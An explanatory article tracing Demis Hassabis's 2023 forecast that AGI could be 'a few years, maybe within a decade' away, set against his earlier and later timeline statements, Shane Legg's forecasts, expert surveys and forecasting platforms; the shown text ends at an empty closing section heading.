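# Demis Hassabis's 2023 forecast that AGI could be "a few years" away

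## What Hassabis said in May 2023, and what he had said before

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI with human-level ability across all kinds of thinking tasks. A program that plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else is a narrow AI. The British researcher Demis Hassabis has worked towards AGI since at least 2010, when he founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and others. Before that he had been a chess prodigy, designed video games and earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million. The company became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

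On 2 May 2023 Hassabis said that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade" away. The decade ends in May 2033, so it is too early to know whether he was right. But the forecast can already be compared with his other forecasts, other people's judgments, and what AI systems can now do.

### The remark and its wording

Christopher Mims interviewed Hassabis on stage at the Wall Street Journal's Future of Everything Festival in New York. News outlets disagreed about the day. Fox Business' *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here* (2023) gives it as Thursday in the text, but a photo caption on the same page dates the interview to Tuesday 2 May. Fortune's *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) also says Tuesday. On 3 May, the day before that week's Thursday, Business Insider's *Google DeepMind boss predicts AI as powerful as the human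 brain* (2023) was already relaying the Journal's report.

The month before, Google had announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI research arm, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. Google was also trying to defend its search business against ChatGPT, the chatbot from Microsoft-backed OpenAI. Days before the interview, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, had quit Google to warn of the technology's dangers. In March, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month halt to advanced AI development. Hassabis therefore had reasons to sound both confident about Google's research and careful, and he did. He told Mims that developers should proceed in "a cautious manner using the scientific method", with controlled experiments to find out what a system does.

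In press reports, Hassabis called recent progress "pretty incredible" and said, "I don't see any reason why that progress is going to slow down." He thought it might even accelerate. He therefore forecast that "we could be just a few years, maybe within a decade away". He also said that "we'll have very capable, very general systems in the next few years". Bove puts the sentence about general systems before the forecast and Fox Business puts it after, so the order in which Hassabis said them is uncertain. None of the quoted sentences contains the term AGI, but both articles say the forecast was about AGI, which the journalists explain in their own words as AI that matches human intelligence.

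Hassabis's statement about progress is weak on its own, since a slowdown can come even when a person sees no reason for one. But he used the word "so" to make it the premise of his forecast, which means the timeline depends on continued progress. A long stall after 2023 would have weakened the forecast well before any date passed.

Hassabis hedged the forecast with "could" and "maybe" and gave no probability. Taken literally, "we could be just a few years away" means only that AGI might arrive that soon, so its absence in 2028, or even in 2033, would not refute the forecast. But in ordinary conversation, people do not say that something could be a few years off if they put the odds at one in a thousand. A fair reading is that Hassabis thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving within a few years and a greater chance of arriving within ten. This is weaker than a median forecast, which would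 give the date by which he thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived. The "maybe" leaves open whether he put the chance of AGI by 2033 above or below one half.

If "a few years" means three to five, the near end of the forecast is about 2026 to 2028, counting from the interview in May 2023. The outer limit of a decade is May 2033.

Hassabis was firmer about the "very capable, very general systems", saying "we'll have" them rather than "we could have" them, though he didn't define them. A 2022 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Demis Hassabis*, suggests what he may have had in mind. In it he described Gato, a DeepMind model that predicts actions as well as text, as the company's most general agent so far, and said that DeepMind was already scaling it up. A much larger successor to Gato could be very capable and very general and still fall short of a human at many kinds of thinking, so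 Hassabis could be right about general systems even if he is wrong about AGI.

Some of the coverage merged these two predictions and attributed stronger claims to Hassabis than he had made. Business Insider reported that AI as powerful as the human brain could arrive "within the next few years", but the only sentence it quoted with that timeframe was about capable, general systems, and the article omitted his mention of a decade. Fox Business's headline used "will" instead of "could" for human-level AI arriving in "a few years", although the article quoted his full sentence.

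### Legg's forecasts and the 20-year plan

The oldest forecast connected with DeepMind is slightly older than the company. At the end of 2009 Shane Legg, then a researcher at University College London, published his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009), on his blog. He wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and he now replaced the single year with a probability distribution. Its mode (the most likely year) was 2025, and its expected value (the probability-weighted average) was 2028. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. The average was later than the mode because he gave some weight to the years from 2030 to 2040. The median of such a distribution normally lies between the two, here around 2026 or 2027. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, repeated the numbers on another blog that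 December, which confirms the date of the forecast.

Legg reached these dates by considering computing power and algorithms separately. He plotted the speed of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years and extended the line to about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Neuroscience encouraged him on that question. The brain appeared to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and researchers understood that part fairly well. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", but guessed that within ten years machine-learning methods such as deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network, would be good enough to fill its role in an AGI.

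In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman argued that anyone with 90% confidence in such a narrow window needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the very few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had estimates roughly similar to his, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect.

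Legg has kept to the date since. TIME reported in a profile that he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 in 2011, and that he said the prediction went back more than two decades. In February 2022 he said on DeepMind's podcast that he had always put the chance at about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish". However, he may now expect something narrower by that date. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now gives a 50% chance by 2028 of an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which for him includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would come three to six years later. He did not make this distinction in his 2009 post.

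Hassabis has presented Legg's forecasts as the company's own. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast 20VC, available in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, he recalled that Legg used to write blog posts predicting the date of AGI. They had extrapolated computing power and algorithmic progress, Hassabis said, and "we predicted it would take around 20 years from when we started out". Twenty years from 2010 is 2030, close to Legg's expected value of 2028. Hassabis had also described DeepMind as a 20-year project in an earlier interview, according to a listener's notes, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind the podcast*.

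The posts from 2009 onwards are good evidence of what Legg believed, but only indirect evidence of what Hassabis believed, since he names Legg as the author and says that "we" made the prediction. Hassabis was certainly working towards AGI at the time. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a talk he gave in San Francisco in August 2010 on different approaches to building it, which shows his aim but not the date he had in mind. Two founders planning a company around AGI quite plausibly shared a rough schedule, and the number Hassabis remembers fits what Legg was publishing. Still, the evidence that Hassabis himself expected AGI around 2030 is mainly what he said many years later.

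### His public statements from 2015 to January 2023

On 4 November 2015, five years into the supposed 20-year plan, Hassabis gave a much longer timeline in a lecture at the British Museum for the Royal Television Society and the Institution of Engineering and Technology. Bell (2015), in *Will smart machines out-create us?*, quoted him as saying that "human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away", although he wanted the debate about its ethics to start at once. When a questioner raised the physicist Stephen Hawking's fears about AI, Hassabis answered that current problems were much more prosaic and that the science-fiction scenarios were also "many decades away".

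The setting probably influenced his tone, since much of the audience worked in television and wanted to know whether machines would take their jobs. Hassabis told them that most of their jobs were safe for a long time, and that directing films as well as Ridley Scott would be among the last things a computer could do, "if ever". He was still open about his company's ambitions, calling DeepMind an Apollo programme for AI. He explained AGI as "a general learning system", unlike IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not have played noughts and crosses. "Many decades" is imprecise, but it can hardly mean fewer than three, which gives 2045 or later.

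By March 2022 the estimate had come down. Hannah Fry, the host of DeepMind's podcast, asked Hassabis when he would bet on AGI arriving. In *DeepMind* (2022), a set of excerpts from the series, he answers that it is "coming relatively soon" and that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it "in the next decade or two", which implies 2032 to 2042. Later in the conversation Fry referred to his "20-year prediction". Her phrase most naturally refers to the answer he had just given, so it is poor evidence for the founding plan, which pointed to 2030 rather than 2042.

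TIME published his last long interview before the festival, *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*, on 12 January 2023. He warned that AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilization, and he urged his competitors not to move fast and break things. He talked at length about what AGI might do for society and how to share the wealth it could create, but he gave no date for its arrival.

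### Whether the remark shortened his timeline

| Date of statement | Speaker | Forecast | Implied years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | Legg | Mode 2025, expected value 2028 | 2018 to 2036 (90% range) | Legg |
| April 2026, recalling 2010 | Hassabis | Around 20 years from the founding | About 2030 | Versolexis |
| November 2015 | Hassabis | "Many decades away" | 2045 or later | Bell |
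| March 2022 | Hassabis | "In the next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 | *DeepMind* |
| May 2023 | Hassabis | "A few years, maybe within a decade" | 2026 to 2033 | Bove |

The remark put AGI sooner than Hassabis's earlier public statements had. The difference from his 2015 forecast was at least a dozen years. The change from March 2022 was smaller but happened faster. His range then began in 2032, and the one he gave 14 months later ended in 2033. In the trade press, AI Business' *Google DeepMind CEO* said that AGI had long seemed many decades away, if it was possible at all, and cited his remark as a sign that this perception might be changing.

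Hassabis's 2023 forecast did not shorten the founding plan's timeline. The plan's date, 2030, falls towards the later end of the range he gave in 2023. If the plan was really his, his 2015 and 2022 statements need explaining, because his public estimates in those years were later than his company's schedule.

One explanation is that he changed his mind because AI improved faster than he had expected. He gave this reason himself in May 2023, when he went straight from the "incredible" progress of the last few years to the forecast. In 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about scaling, the practice of making models more capable by giving them more data and computing power. In Patel's published transcript, *Demis Hassabis*, he says that almost everyone was surprised by how far scaling had gone and calls the large models "almost unreasonably effective". He says that five or more years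 earlier, he would have thought a system might need another algorithmic breakthrough before it could form concepts and abstractions. Needing one fewer breakthrough is a good reason to expect AGI sooner. But he also told Patel that large models would probably be only part of an AGI, which would also need a way to plan and search.

Another possibility is that Hassabis expected AGI around 2030 all along and gave longer dates in public because short ones sounded foolish. Legg recalled in *DeepMind* that 10 or 12 years earlier the field had regarded AGI as "lunatic fringe", and that other researchers would roll their eyes and walk away. In the comments under his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* says that accepting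 the possibility of AGI was a fringe view even in 2022, though Hassabis had always been a believer. A speaker who wanted to calm an audience worried by Hawking also had reason to say "many decades". This makes the explanation believable for 2015, but the evidence is circumstantial because it concerns the climate of opinion and not anything Hassabis is known to have said in private at the time. Legg was also willing to publish his dates under his own name despite that climate.

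Commercial pressure might also have played a part, since a short timeline suits the head of a newly merged laboratory whose parent company is trying to catch up with a rival. But it could explain at most the last step, from "a decade or two" to "a few years", and the only evidence for that is the timing. Hassabis had already come down from "many decades" to "a decade or two" by March 2022, more than a year before the merger and about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There is also no sign that he had changed what he meant by AGI. In 2015 he spoke of human-level general AI, and the press in 2023 understood his forecast in the same sense.

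The evidence best supports the view that Hassabis really changed his mind in response to progress, though he was probably also being cautious in public in 2015. This is hard to reconcile with the account he gave in 2026. When Stebbings asked whether his estimate had changed, he answered "not really" and said that the work was on track, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reported that his assessment had not changed since 2010. Legg's estimate did stay roughly the same, but Hassabis's public forecasts in 2015 and 2022 both pointed to dates after 2030.

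## His forecasts since, from 2023 to 2026

Hassabis has forecast AGI about a dozen times since May 2023, mostly in answer to interviewers. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, the shortest wait he has given. The predicted arrival years have changed less than the predicted waits, and until early 2026 they moved both later and earlier.

### From 2024 to February 2026

In 2024 Hassabis told Dwarkesh Patel that he would not be surprised to see AGI-like systems within the next decade. Taken literally, this moved his outer limit from 2033 to 2034, but he probably didn't intend a one-year change, since he was speaking in decades.

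His next two answers are harder to reconcile. On the Big Technology podcast in January 2025, he said AGI was three to five years away. In March he told reporters in London it was five to ten years away. The first range ends in January 2030, two months before the second begins.

In May 2025 he appeared with Google co-founder Sergey Brin at the company's I/O developer conference. When the interviewer asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, Brin said before and Hassabis said just after. In June he told WIRED that there was about a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, the first probability he gave in this series of forecasts. Fortune (2025) covered the interview for his prediction that an "era of radical abundance" would follow, in which people would explore the galaxy.

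In January 2026 Hassabis discussed AGI at Davos with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a World Economic Forum session titled *The Day After AGI*. He put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at about 50%. In a Bloomberg interview on 20 January, summarised by Stellar Moments, he called talk of the singularity "very premature". The singularity is a term from science fiction and futurism for a period when AI transforms civilisation. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February, he gave a longer timeline of five to eight years.

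### From April to October 2026

From April onwards his forecasts put AGI closer. He told Harry Stebbings, the host of 20VC, that there was "a very good chance of it being within the next 5 years", according to the transcript on Versolexis. On 19 May he closed Google I/O with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity", which Semafor reported he and his colleagues had debated. This was a marked change from "very premature" four months earlier, though not a complete reversal, since the line still implies that the singularity is some way off. He told an audience at Stanford that week that by the singularity he meant the era around the arrival of AGI, and that much work remained.

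He gave two very similar dates around the same time. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now thought 2029 was possible. At Stanford he said "2030 plus or minus a year", as quoted in Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. The year appears wrongly as "20, 30" in Stanford's own automated transcript, in McDowell (2026). Stanford published the transcript on 18 June, but the university's president, Jonathan Levin, mentions that the Google event took place earlier that week, so the forecast dates from May.

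On 14 July, Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". The essay proposed an American standards body to test the most advanced models before release. In an accompanying interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body running within months, ideally by the end of the year. He would have had less reason to hurry if he had expected AGI in the 2040s, although he was also worried about the dangers of existing models.

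On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Hassabis told staff in a memo that he felt AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). His decision is consistent with expecting AGI soon, but the company had other reasons to reorganise. According to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), its next flagship model was months late, and it had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic.

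His latest forecast comes from a profile in WSJ Magazine, which named him its technology innovator of the year. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he expects AGI in two to three years, and quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

### The implied years

| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Implied years | Stated probability |
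|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | "Just a few years, maybe within a decade" | 2026 to 2033 | None |
| 2024 | Interview with Patel | Would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade | By 2034 | None |
| January 2025 | Big Technology podcast | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | None |
| March 2025 | Press briefing in London | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | None |
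| May 2025 | Google I/O, with Brin | Just after 2030 | Early 2030s | None |
| June 2025 | Interview with WIRED | Within five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | About 50% |
| January 2026 | Davos | By the end of the decade | By 2030 | About 50% |
| February 2026 | Delhi | Five to eight years | 2031 to 2034 | None |
| April 2026 | Interview with Stebbings | Within five years | By 2031 | "Very good chance" |
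| May 2026 | Interview with Axios | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | None |
| May 2026 | Stanford | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 | None |
| July 2026 | Essay | "Only a few short years away" | 2029 to 2031, if "a few" means three to five | "Probably" |
| October 2026 | WSJ Magazine | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | None |

Like the 2024 forecast, three later ones extend beyond May 2033, the end of the decade Hassabis mentioned in 2023: the March 2025 window by 22 months, the June 2025 window by 25 months, and the Delhi window by nine months. So in 2025 and early 2026 he thought it quite possible that AGI would take longer than that decade. This is consistent with the 2023 remark, which included a "maybe", but it shows that he did not regard 2033 as a deadline.

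His forecast window moved later at times and earlier at others. Between January and March 2025, the near end moved about two years later and the far end about five years later. The largest shift to earlier dates came between February and October 2026, when the near end moved from 2031 to 2028 and the far end from 2034 to 2029.

The October 2026 forecast is less of a departure when compared with Hassabis's January 2025 forecast of "three to five years". Twenty-one months later, that forecast would leave about one to three years, and Hassabis said two to three. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), called this his most pressing forecast yet. The wait is the shortest he has forecast, but the earliest date it implies, October 2028, is nine months later than the earliest date implied by his January 2025 forecast.

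However, he shortened his timeline during 2026. 澎湃新闻 reports the Stanford forecast as "three to five years", give or take a year at most. That differs from the transcript, but three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, the same range as "2030 plus or minus a year". By October, five months later, the far end had moved from 2031 to 2029, which the passage of time alone can't explain.

If "a few years" in the 2023 remark meant three to five, that period ends in May 2028, five months before the October window opens. If Hassabis's current forecast is right, AGI will come slightly later than "just a few years" suggested in 2023, but at least three and a half years before the decade following that remark ends.

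### Why the forecasts are not one number

Plotting these dates on a graph wouldn't show a reliable trend, because the forecasts are different kinds of claims. "Could be" means that a date is possible. A 50% chance by a given year makes that year a median forecast. A "very good chance" is higher than 50%, but one listener might take it to mean 65% and another 90%. "Two to three years" has no stated probability, and could be a best guess or a range that he is fairly sure of.

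Hassabis told Stebbings that he has "a probability distribution around the timings". Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030 and 80% by the end of 2034. She can truthfully say that AGI could be less than three years away, that it has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and that it has a very good chance of arriving by the end of 2034. A journalist who reduced each statement to a date would report forecasts up to six years apart, even though all three describe the same distribution.

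This may explain some of the movement in the table. The January and March 2025 windows could describe the early and late parts of one wide distribution. His June 2025 forecast is ambiguous even though it includes a number. If he meant a 50% chance by 2030 and a higher chance by 2035, his Davos forecast seven months later was the same. If he meant a 50% chance by 2035, his median moved five years closer between June 2025 and January 2026. That reading would also mean that in June 2025 he thought AGI would probably not arrive by May 2033.

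Reporters' summaries add to the confusion. Heise's *The next Einstein could be an AI* says Hassabis expects AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest", which turns a range into a lower limit.

Different wording cannot easily explain the change from February to April 2026, though. The window he gave in Delhi began in February 2031, but two months later he saw a very good chance that AGI would arrive by April 2031. If he believed the same thing both times, he left most of the probability out of the Delhi window, which would be an odd way to give a forecast. He had not adopted a less demanding definition of AGI either. He told Stebbings that DeepMind had always defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and his July essay has almost the same definition.

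### His reasons for moving closer

Hassabis gave Axios two reasons in May 2026: the industry seemed to have found the right technical path, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were starting to work. He told Semafor that coding was "starting to work properly" and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. At the same conference, Google showed its Antigravity 2.0 software building a computer operating system for less than $1,000, a job that Semafor said would once have taken teams of engineers months.

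Working agents could bring AGI closer because they are a step towards general ability and because they help researchers build the next systems faster. Hassabis called the second effect "soft self-improvement". Coding agents make engineers much more productive, but the systems do not yet improve on their own.

However, a forecaster should shorten his timeline only if progress beats his expectations. If he predicted useful agents for 2026 and they arrive that year, he has only confirmed his schedule. Hassabis said at Stanford that progress had beaten his expectations, because several things he had thought were "maybe a bit further out" had already arrived. This is the best reason he has given, but it is hard to check because he did not name the things.

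In an interview published by CMSWire, Hassabis said the only question in his mind was whether large models would be a key component of AGI or the only one. In April 2026 he told Stebbings that there "might be a 50/50 chance" that AGI still needed breakthroughs, with continual learning among the missing abilities. He expected researchers to build any such additions on top of today's models, so he can consistently believe that the current approach is right but incomplete. But nobody can schedule a breakthrough, so an even chance of needing one should make a forecast of two or three years rather uncertain. He also said that scaling still brought substantial returns, though somewhat smaller ones than at first. He considered computing power the main bottleneck because researchers need it to test new ideas as well as to train bigger models.

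澎湃新闻 says that Hassabis based his October forecast partly on Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug research company he runs. The company raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 and reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules. This is weak support for a forecast about AGI. The funding reflects what investors expect, and success in drug design doesn't show that a system can do other things. At Stanford, Hassabis himself described AlphaFold as a specialised system.

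Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen "a little bit provocative" terms partly because governments and economists were not taking AGI seriously enough. This makes "foothills of the singularity" weaker evidence of what he expects. There is less reason to doubt the 2030 date he gave that week, because he had also used it at Davos, when he was playing down the singularity. At Stanford he criticised some of his peers for being "way too certain", and in his July essay he wrote that nobody knows for sure what will happen next.

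### Whether he has been on track since 2010

In April 2026 Hassabis said his estimate had not really changed. This was partly right, since the founding plan's date of 2030 falls inside or at the edge of most of his forecasts since 2023. But the Delhi window, only two months old at the time, began after 2030, and the October window ends before 2030. By then he was describing himself as "updating nearer and nearer", which contradicts his April claim.

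At Stanford, Hassabis also said of DeepMind's early years that there were "many moments where I thought it wasn't going to work". One of the first came when the company was training a system to play the Atari game Pong from the pixels on the screen. For months the system could not win a point. With money running out, Hassabis wondered whether the company was 10 or even 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon whole games. He could have had such doubts and kept to his plan, but his confidence in the 2030 date can't have been constant.

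Hassabis said that if he could have waved a magic wand, he would have built AGI slowly in a research facility like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. By his estimate, it might then have arrived ten years later, around 2040. Instead, the success of chatbots surprised him and set off a commercial race. If AGI does arrive in 2030, that will be partly because of a race he did not want. The 2010 forecast would still be correct, but partly by luck, unless he and Legg had allowed for such a race. Legg's published reasoning in 2009 was about computing power and algorithms.

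There is also no agreed way to measure how much of the work is done. Hassabis can point to impressive systems, but the missing abilities might take two years or fifteen. Calling the 20-year project "on track" after 16 years assumes that they will take about four.

### What his own record can show

Hassabis has been fairly consistent about the rough period. Since January 2025 every window he has given has fallen between 2028 and 2035, and he has never gone back to "many decades". From February to October 2026 he moved his forecast closer, and he said so.

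A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to shorten his timeline should shorten it now. Good forecasts therefore tend to move unpredictably, and a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster has been reacting too slowly. Eight months is too short a run to conclude this about Hassabis, particularly since his forecasts moved in both directions in 2025, and 2026 may simply have brought a lot of news that pointed the same way. Still, he could have extended the trend himself and subtracted another year from his latest date, and the fact that he didn't is a reason to be wary of doing so.

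His forecasts can't yet be judged for accuracy, because none of his windows for AGI has ended. How consistent they have been doesn't show whether they are right. The October 2026 window will be the first to end completely, in October 2029.

Some of his predictions on related subjects can be checked sooner. In January 2026, according to Stellar Moments, he expected a breakthrough in robotics within 18 months to two years, or by January 2028. In July he told Axios that openly available models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities within 18 months, also by January 2028. In October, according to Kanchwala, he warned of a serious AI security incident within roughly two years. The robotics forecast will be the best test of his judgment of timing, because it concerns technical progress and he didn't qualify it with "could".

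## How other forecasters and critics judged it

### Reception in May 2023

Most headlines gave the near end of Hassabis's forecast and left out the far end. The Independent ran *DeepMind boss says human-level AI is just a few years away*, Tom's Guide ran *Google DeepMind CEO claims we're 'just a few years away'*, and Bove and AI Business had similar headlines. All four articles quoted "maybe within a decade" in the text, and Fox Business put "within a decade" in its subheading. But someone who read only the headlines would have thought Hassabis expected AGI by about 2028, when he had allowed for 2033.

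The Independent noted that the forecast put AGI much sooner than previous predictions had. It quoted Nando de Freitas, a DeepMind research director, who had said the year before that "it's all about scale now". De Freitas was more confident than Hassabis and thought that making models bigger, faster and safer would be enough to produce AGI.

Several journalists connected the remark with Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. AI Business wrote that Hassabis was echoing Hinton, which was only partly true. Recent progress had changed both men's minds, but Hinton's estimate was longer. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he now thought general-purpose AI might take "20 years or less", Fortune (2023) reported. His outer limit was therefore 2043, ten years later than Hassabis's.

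Bove and Fox Business also mentioned the open letter calling for a pause. Bove added a Stanford poll in which 36% of AI experts said AGI could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". The coverage focused more on whether AGI would be safe than on whether Hassabis had the date right, and none of these articles quoted anyone who disputed the date. Concern about the pace of development has since become common among researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems.

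### Researchers' surveys and forecasting platforms

Five months after the remark, the research group AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. Respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The researchers defined this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey in 2022, the 50% date was 2060.

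The researchers' 2047 date is 14 years after the end of the decade in Hassabis's forecast, but different definitions account for some of the gap. The researchers' milestone requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical tasks, while Hassabis's AGI only has to match human thinking. The researchers also gave their more demanding milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If Hassabis's "could be just a few years" meant only that AGI had a serious chance of arriving that soon, they did not disagree with him very much.

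Researchers' predicted dates had not been getting steadily earlier before the sudden move to 2047. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, had an overall median of 2040. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 gave 2061 and 2060. The surveys polled different groups, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but it makes the move to 2047 look less like part of a long trend.

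The newest expert figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. A commercially available system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, gave the same probability and a median of 2047.

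These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so they make it sound closer than the panel expected. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039. The panel was therefore far more sceptical than Hassabis, who told Stebbings the same April that there was a very good chance of AGI within five years. The panel's definition is stricter than his because it requires a commercial product at a limited price, but looser because a system could meet it without making great scientific discoveries.

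Forecasting platforms and groups that specialise in AI give much earlier dates. In late October 2026, the median on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, was November 2030 for the first general AI system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That is within a year or so of most of Hassabis's dates, even though the site's criteria for AGI include robotics, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. The site's users have also been too early. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for a weaker form of general AI, but by October 2026 that median had moved to September 2027. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 from an earlier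 survey of people who chose to take part in a forecasting exercise.

| Forecast | Date | What has to arrive | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than workers at every task | 2047 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 survey | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
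| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 |

By November 2026 some specialists expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027, a standard at least as demanding as Hassabis's definition of AGI.

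### Other executives

In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to surpass humans "in almost everything" within two to three years. He avoids the term AGI, which he finds problematic, but his milestone is at least close to Hassabis's. A year later, on stage with Hassabis at Davos, he said an earlier forecast of 2026 or 2027 would not turn out to be far off. OpenAI's Sam Altman has been vaguer. *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying, without giving a date, that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI".

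Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away. If he still thinks so, he expects it after May 2034, at least four and a half years after Hassabis's current window ends. The gap between Hassabis's and Amodei's forecasts has almost closed. The window Amodei gave in January 2025 ends in January 2028, and the one Hassabis gave in October 2026 begins nine months later.

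### The missing breakthroughs

Hassabis's forecasts are somewhat hard to reconcile with his own account of what AI still lacks. In a January 2025 interview, he listed several missing abilities and then said that AGI was three to five years away. Researchers had been working on some of those problems for decades. If AGI required five independent advances, each with an 80% chance of arriving within five years, the chance of all five arriving in time would be about 33%. A forecaster who considers each advance separately may therefore predict a longer timeline than one who asks only when AGI will arrive.

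But the advances are probably not independent. More computing power and better coding agents would help with all of them, and if they all depended on the same thing, the chance would stay at 80%. The age of a problem is also a poor guide to when somebody will solve it. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, though, because a proof can be checked and many human abilities have no such test.

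Some critics think the current approach cannot lead to AGI. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, argues that AI based on large language models can't match humans across all domains because it lacks their common sense and ability to learn from few examples. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found his own company, also considers language models a dead end for human-level AI and wants systems that learn how the physical world works. Hassabis partly agrees, but he expects to build on large models rather than replace them.

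Marcus has been wrong about the pace of progress. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of advance in mathematics that AI has since made, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". This is a good reason to doubt Marcus's sense of timing but a weaker one to doubt his argument about common sense, because a system could prove difficult theorems and still make mistakes that a child would not.

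### The history of failed forecasts

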